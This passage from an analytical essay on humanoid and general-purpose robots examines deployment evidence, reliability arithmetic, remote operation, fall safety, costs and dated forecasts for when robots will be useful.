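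Agility also reports more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5. Dynamo, a venture capital firm, says the whole sum comes from one contract for 1,000 robots over three years, and the buyer receives warrants (rights to buy Agility's shares) in proportion to its order. The buyer therefore has a reason to order beyond wanting the robots. According to Infobae, the order depends on Digit 5 meeting undisclosed targets for how much it handles, its uptime and how accurately it places items.

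The robotics company Figure says in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025) that its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's South Carolina factory in over 1,250 hours of running time. That comes to about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. Figure says its goal was a shift with no human interventions, but that doesn't show how many there were.

In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI timed a robot from the Chinese company Galbot working in a pharmaceutical warehouse. The robot took boxes off the shelves and dropped them into a chute for delivery workers, at around 40 seconds per item. Galbot says its newer installations are twice as fast. The company had to train the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked, so its abilities were not very general.

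Robots for the home depend even more on people. When 1X launched its household humanoid, Neo, in October 2025, a person off to the side was steering it, according to NDTV's *Robots Pour Cocktails And Run Marathons, But Still Can't Multitask*. A year later, Neo still needed a remote operator for most tasks, according to *AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon*, an October 2026 MIT Technology Review article summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The same article reports that Elon Musk said in January that only some of Tesla's Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in its factories. Musk has reason to present Optimus favourably, which makes his modest description more credible.

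| Robot | Work | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Moves totes to a conveyor | More than 100,000 totes at one site | GXO, the customer |
| Figure 02 | Loaded metal parts at BMW | More than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours | Figure |
| Galbot's robot | Picks boxes in a pharmaceutical warehouse | About 40 seconds an item | A visiting reporter |
| Neo | Household chores | Operator needed for most tasks | MIT Technology Review |
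| Optimus | Simple tasks in Tesla's factories | No figures | Musk |

Other humanoids, such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas at Hyundai and Hexagon's AEON at a BMW site, were still in trials in mid-2026. Most humanoids that companies ship do no ordinary work. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to *Humanoid robots are coming*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of how much useful work humanoids do.

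### The reliability that work demands

A robot that succeeds at each of 20 independent steps 95 percent of the time completes all 20 only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete all 20 steps 99 percent of the time, it would need to succeed at each one 99.95 percent of the time.

Even a one-step job requires high reliability when a robot repeats it hundreds of times a shift. At 40 seconds an item, a robot meant to work unattended handles 720 items in eight hours. If it fails on one item in twenty, it fails 36 times, and if each failure takes three minutes to fix, someone spends almost two hours of the shift fixing them. If it fails once in 500 items, a success rate of 99.8 percent, there are only one or two failures per shift.

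| Success rate per operation | Chance that 20 in a row succeed | Failures in a shift of 720 | Failure-free trials needed as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 36 | 59 |
| 99% | 82% | 7 | 299 |
| 99.8% | 96% | 1.4 | about 1,500 |
| 99.98% | 99.6% | 0.14 | about 15,000 |

The last column gives the number of trials a robot must complete without a failure before an observer can be 95 percent confident that it reaches the rate in the first column. A robot with a true success rate of 99.8 percent would complete 1,500 operations without a failure only about one time in twenty, so a practical test would have to be longer and allow for a few failures. Most published tests of robot models use a few dozen attempts per task, which is enough to tell a bad robot from a promising one but too few to show that a robot could work unsupervised in a warehouse.

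This calculation underestimates how often a robot finishes a task if it can correct its own mistakes. Suppose a robot fails at 5 percent of steps but detects and repairs four fifths of those failures. Only 1 percent of steps then stay wrong, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36 to 82 percent. Teaching a robot to recover can therefore help as much as making it fail one fifth as often. But a robot can't repair failures it doesn't notice, and these can be the worst. A worker can pick up a box that the Galbot robot drops on the floor, but if the robot puts the wrong medicine in the chute, the mistake may reach a patient.

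Treating failures as independent is also a simplification. A robot that misjudges one shiny package will probably misjudge the next ten of the same kind, so failures come in clusters. A warehouse's robots could work perfectly one day and be unusable the next, even though their average performance looks fine. Years of work test this better than a short trial. Hindustan Times points out that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, and that a dusty factory or greasy kitchen makes it harder still.

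Videos are the weakest evidence of a robot's reliability because a recorded success doesn't show how often the robot fails. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that a demonstration may be the one success in a hundred attempts, or that its makers may have arranged the scene to avoid anything the robot can't do.

### Help from a distance

If a robot can't handle 99.8 percent of cases by itself, a company can have a person handle the rest remotely. Waymo's remote staff send commands to its driverless taxis when the software has low confidence in what to do next. The taxis show that this approach can work well but can also fail.

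On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the street and added to the traffic jams. The company explained why a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it should go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited for replies.

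The number of people needed is at least

cars × requests per hour × minutes per request / 60

Suppose there are 1,000 cars, each asks for help once an hour, and each request takes half a minute. Nine people can handle these requests. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 100 people, and nine can answer only about one request in eleven. These figures are invented, but they show why a service that needs little help on average can run smoothly for months and then fail everywhere on the same evening, when every car needs help at once.

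Waymo could fix this fault by giving its cars information about power cuts, but that would not prevent other unexpected problems. Brooks reports that Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and that its cars caused traffic jams lasting hours across the north of San Francisco on July 4, when crowds came to see the fireworks.

Household robots could face the same difficulty every evening, when thousands of families ask for the dishes to be done after dinner. They would also need more of each operator's time. Waymo's staff give a car a short command and let it carry on, whereas an operator who steers Neo's arms has to stay until the task is finished. If robots need a person for a fraction h of their working time, one operator can serve at most 1/h of them. That limit is fewer than two robots if h is 60 percent and a hundred if h is 1 percent, though a company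 would need to assign fewer to avoid making customers wait.

Remote help may still be good business. Hindustan Times describes companies that use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles. This replaces a local worker with part of a remote worker's time, so it can be cheaper even if the vehicles are not autonomous. Companies can also use the operators' corrections as training data. But customers who use such a service for a home robot have to accept that a stranger may see into their kitchen through its cameras. Forecasters who count remotely assisted robots as autonomous will overestimate how far the technology has advanced.

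Brooks says that food-delivery robots on city pavements need at least three people for every delivery: one to put the food in, one to take it out and a remote operator for emergencies. He contrasts them with the wheeled robots from his own company, Robust AI, which work without remote operators in warehouses and factories, where people on the spot can grab a robot and redirect it. Brooks has an interest in the comparison, and his robots have a much easier job than travelling down a street, but the example shows that a company can do without remote operators if it makes the job narrow enough.

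### Falls and emergency stops

With a better model, robots would need less help, but many other problems in robotics would remain. In *Robots Still Suck*, ChinaTalk's reporters at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning recall a roboticist telling them a year earlier that a perfect general-purpose robot brain would get robots only about 20 percent of the way to having any real effect on the world. The number is a guess, but the remaining problems are easy to list, and safety is the most serious.

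In his essay on dexterity, Brooks argues that full-size walking humanoids are dangerous to be near and advises people to stay at least three metres away. A two-legged robot keeps its balance by putting energy into its legs whenever it starts to tip. If it falls anyway, its heavy limbs may still be moving fast and can hit somebody. A large robot may be dangerous even if a small one seems harmless, because doubling every dimension multiplies the mass by eight.

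The energy that a falling robot releases is roughly

E = m × g × h

where m is its mass, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and h is how far its centre of mass drops. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres releases about 620 joules. A robot half as tall, with the same proportions, has an eighth of the mass and half as far to fall, so it releases a sixteenth as much, or about 39 joules. Brooks does not think the danger is permanent, but he expects walking humanoids to remain too unsafe for close contact with people unless engineers develop new kinds of mechanical systems for them.

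An ordinary emergency stop doesn't solve this problem, because a robot standing on two legs collapses when somebody cuts its power. Cutting the power to a factory arm makes it safe, or nearly so.

Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* says that Digit 5 detects people with several kinds of sensor, then avoids them, stops or sits down. It uses lights and sounds to signal its next movement to bystanders. A separate safety controller oversees the response when someone comes too close. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, adds that Digit 5 puts down its load before it squats, and that it carries a tablet with an emergency-stop button.

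But sitting down takes time. If the robot needs two seconds to put down a box and sit, and a person walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second, it has to start when the person is three metres away. In a busy aisle, it might spend much of the day sitting. A robot that lets people come closer before it sits gets more work done, but has less time to reach a safe position.

A representative of Brain Corp, which makes robots for narrow jobs such as cleaning floors, told NDTV that learned robot policies are "nowhere close" to the necessary safety levels, because they don't behave the same way twice and even their builders can't fully see why they act as they do. The separate controller is also a good response to this criticism, because engineers don't have to understand a policy completely if a simpler system can overrule it. But that system has to detect the danger, and Agility says its detection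 of people relies on AI too.

Nobody can yet judge these claims from experience, because Agility expects to deliver the first Digit 5 robots to customers in the first half of 2027. Agility describes Digit 5 as its first robot engineered to work close to people without physical barriers, so the 65,000 hours that earlier models worked are little evidence of how safe it will be. An earlier Digit passed an independent field evaluation against workplace safety standards on a customer's production line. Agility is also helping to write ISO 25785-1, the first international safety standard for humanoids. The committee benefits from its experience, and the company gains some influence over rules it will have to follow.

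A robot that keeps its balance can still hurt people. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where a resident asks a humanoid to run a bath, "nice and toasty". The robot could do that without touching anybody and still scald a person who can't feel heat well. A motion sensor can't prevent this. The robot has to judge what is safe for that resident, and a better model would help a great deal with that.

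Wheels avoid part of the problem because a wheeled robot can stop without having to balance. Reflex, a robot from a Brooklyn company of the same name, has two arms on a wheeled pedestal, but it can't climb stairs. Makers can also choose weaker motors, though a robot too weak to hurt anyone would also be too weak to lift a patient out of bed. Weaker motors are one reason Hindustan Times expects early robots to do light work, perhaps around the home.

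### Batteries, wear and hands

Digit 5 works for 90 minutes and then charges for nine, so it would work almost 22 hours a day. Its predecessor worked two hours for each hour on the charger. But Digit 5 would charge about 5,300 times a year on this schedule, and batteries lose capacity as they age, so a robot in its third year may not be able to keep it up.

Joints and wires also wear out. Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bends once every five seconds for 20 hours a day reaches that number in under four years, which is less than the five years Agility assumes a Digit robot lasts. At BMW, Figure found that its robots' forearms, which pack motors and cables into a small space, failed most often. A model can sometimes reduce wear by moving a robot more gently, but worn parts still need to be repaired.

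The best robot hands are still very expensive. ChinaTalk found that the top hands from Sharpa, the leading maker at the conference, cost $50,000 each. A pair would cost far more than a whole humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (roughly $23,000) in 2025. Cheap humanoids and highly dexterous ones are different products for now, so a forecast that combines the price of one with the abilities of the other would be misleading. A US rule introduced in July 2026 also restricts imports of new foreign humanoids and their parts.

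### What an hour of robot work costs

A cheap robot can be expensive to use if it is slow. The cost of the work that a person would do in one hour is

monthly fee / (hours worked × speed relative to a person) + cost of help

Dynamo calculates that Digit costs the same as warehouse labour if it operates about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts each working day. With a monthly fee of $8,500, that implies labour at about $26 an hour. The result holds only if the robot works as fast as a person and needs no help. At half the speed, it would have to work 660 hours a month to break even. Digit 5's charging breaks leave at most 664 hours, so it would have to work day and night with almost no other downtime.

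It is unclear whether Agility can make money at that price. A three-year contract brings in about $306,000 per robot, while the materials for the previous model cost $125,000. Black sees a mismatch between that cost and the roughly $100,000 a year that customers will pay, which is too pessimistic because it compares the cost with only one year of revenue. But the company also has to assemble, install, maintain and insure the robots, and it plans to recover the cost over five years, while its one large order lasts three.

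The consulting firm McKinsey, which Black cites, estimated in October 2025 that humanoids must cost between $20,000 and $50,000 each to compete with human labour. Neo costs $20,000, so something besides price is evidently keeping robots out of kitchens. A $20,000 robot used for two hours a day over five years (3,650 hours) would cost about $5.50 an hour before repairs and electricity. Paying an operator $20 an hour to steer it for half that time would almost triple the cost. Autonomy would therefore reduce a home robot's hourly cost more than cheaper motors would.

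### Forecasts with dates

People who forecast general-purpose robots often have very different machines in mind. Some predict the year a company will start selling one, and others predict the year one will be useful.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has forecast the earliest date. According to Newsroom America, he claimed in January 2026 that humanoid robots would reach human-level ability within the year. Futurism's *Robots Have a Small Problem* recounts that he had said a year earlier that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was just around the corner, and that in January 2026 he announced it had come. By late November no robot had come close to human-level ability across ordinary physical work, so his forecast will almost certainly prove wrong unless he meant something much narrower, such as running, since a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in Beijing this summer.

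Musk says that Tesla could begin selling Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. Unless he also says what the robot will do without help, this date is of little use for predicting when general-purpose robots will arrive. Tesla could sell Optimus even if it isn't very useful, and 1X has already started selling a humanoid that needs an operator for most of its work.

Sergey Levine, a roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave a more specific forecast in September 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his median date for robots that can run a household by themselves was 2030. He expects robots to become useful at limited jobs, collect data as they work and improve from it. This plan relies on existing kinds of methods and a lot of deployment, so slow sales would delay progress. The few paid jobs described above suggest that this cycle has barely begun, at least for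 humanoids.

Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the California robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself, according to Hindustan Times. He reasons that once a robot can perform a series of dexterous actions reliably, existing AI can plan how to combine them. But robots still lack reliable dexterity, and his argument doesn't show how soon they will acquire it.

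The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* predicts that workable humanoids are not far off, although today's robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet. According to a Romanian summary, Digi24's *„Vor avea un impact economic uluitor”*, the article expects the first hundreds of thousands of humanoids in American laundry rooms and kitchens within 5 to 15 years. The forecast relies on continued scaling and falling hardware prices rather than a discovery.

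Jonathan Hurst has a commercial interest in robots as a co-founder of Agility, but he expects them to take ten years to do useful work in homes. He calls the idea that more training data will be enough "fundamentally flawed", so his forecast seems to allow time for finding a different approach. Yann LeCun gave no date at Davos in January, but said that no company building humanoids knows how to make them smart enough to be useful.

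Brooks has published the earliest dates he considers possible for several robot abilities. He expects that dexterous hands will not be generally available before 2030, though he hopes for them by 2040. He predicts that a robot that can get around almost any American home will not be an expensive product before 2030 or an affordable one before 2035. He now thinks even those dates may be too early, because nobody has shown such a robot in a laboratory. In 2018 he also said that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He now expects this to take much longer, and complains that nobody has funded the basic research it needs.

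| Forecaster | What the robot must do | Date | Is a new discovery needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Match human-level ability | 2026 | No |
| Musk | Be on sale to the public | Possibly by the end of 2027 | No |
| Gajewski | Assemble copies of itself | Before late 2028 | No, if dexterity becomes reliable |
| Levine | Run a household by itself | 2030 (median) | No, but data from working robots is |
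| The Economist | Work in hundreds of thousands of American homes | 2031 to 2041 | No |
| Hurst | Do useful work in homes | About 2036 | Apparently |
| Brooks | Get around almost any American home, at an affordable price | 2035 at the earliest | He does not say |
| Brooks | Help elderly people with several physical tasks | Much later than 2028 | Yes, basic research |

The forecasters who expect robots soon mostly assume that present methods are enough, while Hurst and Brooks doubt it. Their commercial interests don't divide them as clearly. Huang sells chips to robot makers and Musk sells Optimus, but Hurst would also gain if people expected household robots soon. That makes his caution more persuasive, though his company, Agility, sells to factories and loses little by playing down household robots.

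Forecasting panels offer less help here, because their best-known questions concern work on a computer. The Metaculus crowd's forecast for "weakly general AI" is August 2028, but the question doesn't require a robot. Investment banks do forecast robots, but they usually predict the size of the market and are vague about what the robots will be able to do. Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050, whereas companies shipped roughly 15,000 in 2025. For the total to reach a billion, shipments would have to grow by about 50 percent every year for 25 years, even if no robot ever wore out. Agility's plan is much more modest, with around 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and at most 25,000 by 2035.

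Much of the disagreement about dates is about how fast failures will become rarer. Digi24 repeats a claim that the physical abilities of language models double every two months by some measures. A success rate of 43 percent can double only once, to 86 percent, so the failure rate is more useful to track. If it halved every two months, a robot that fails at 5 percent of operations would reach one failure in 500 in just over nine months, but if it halved every year, the same improvement would take more than four and a half years. Training might never achieve it if the last failures came from a missing sense of touch or worn cables.

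Agility will now have to publish its results every quarter. If the customer that ordered 1,000 robots takes delivery and pays for them, Digit 5 will presumably have met its targets for speed, availability and accuracy. That would be good evidence that using humanoids to move boxes is commercially viable, but housework is harder because bedsheets are much more difficult to handle than boxes and homes can have toys on the floor.
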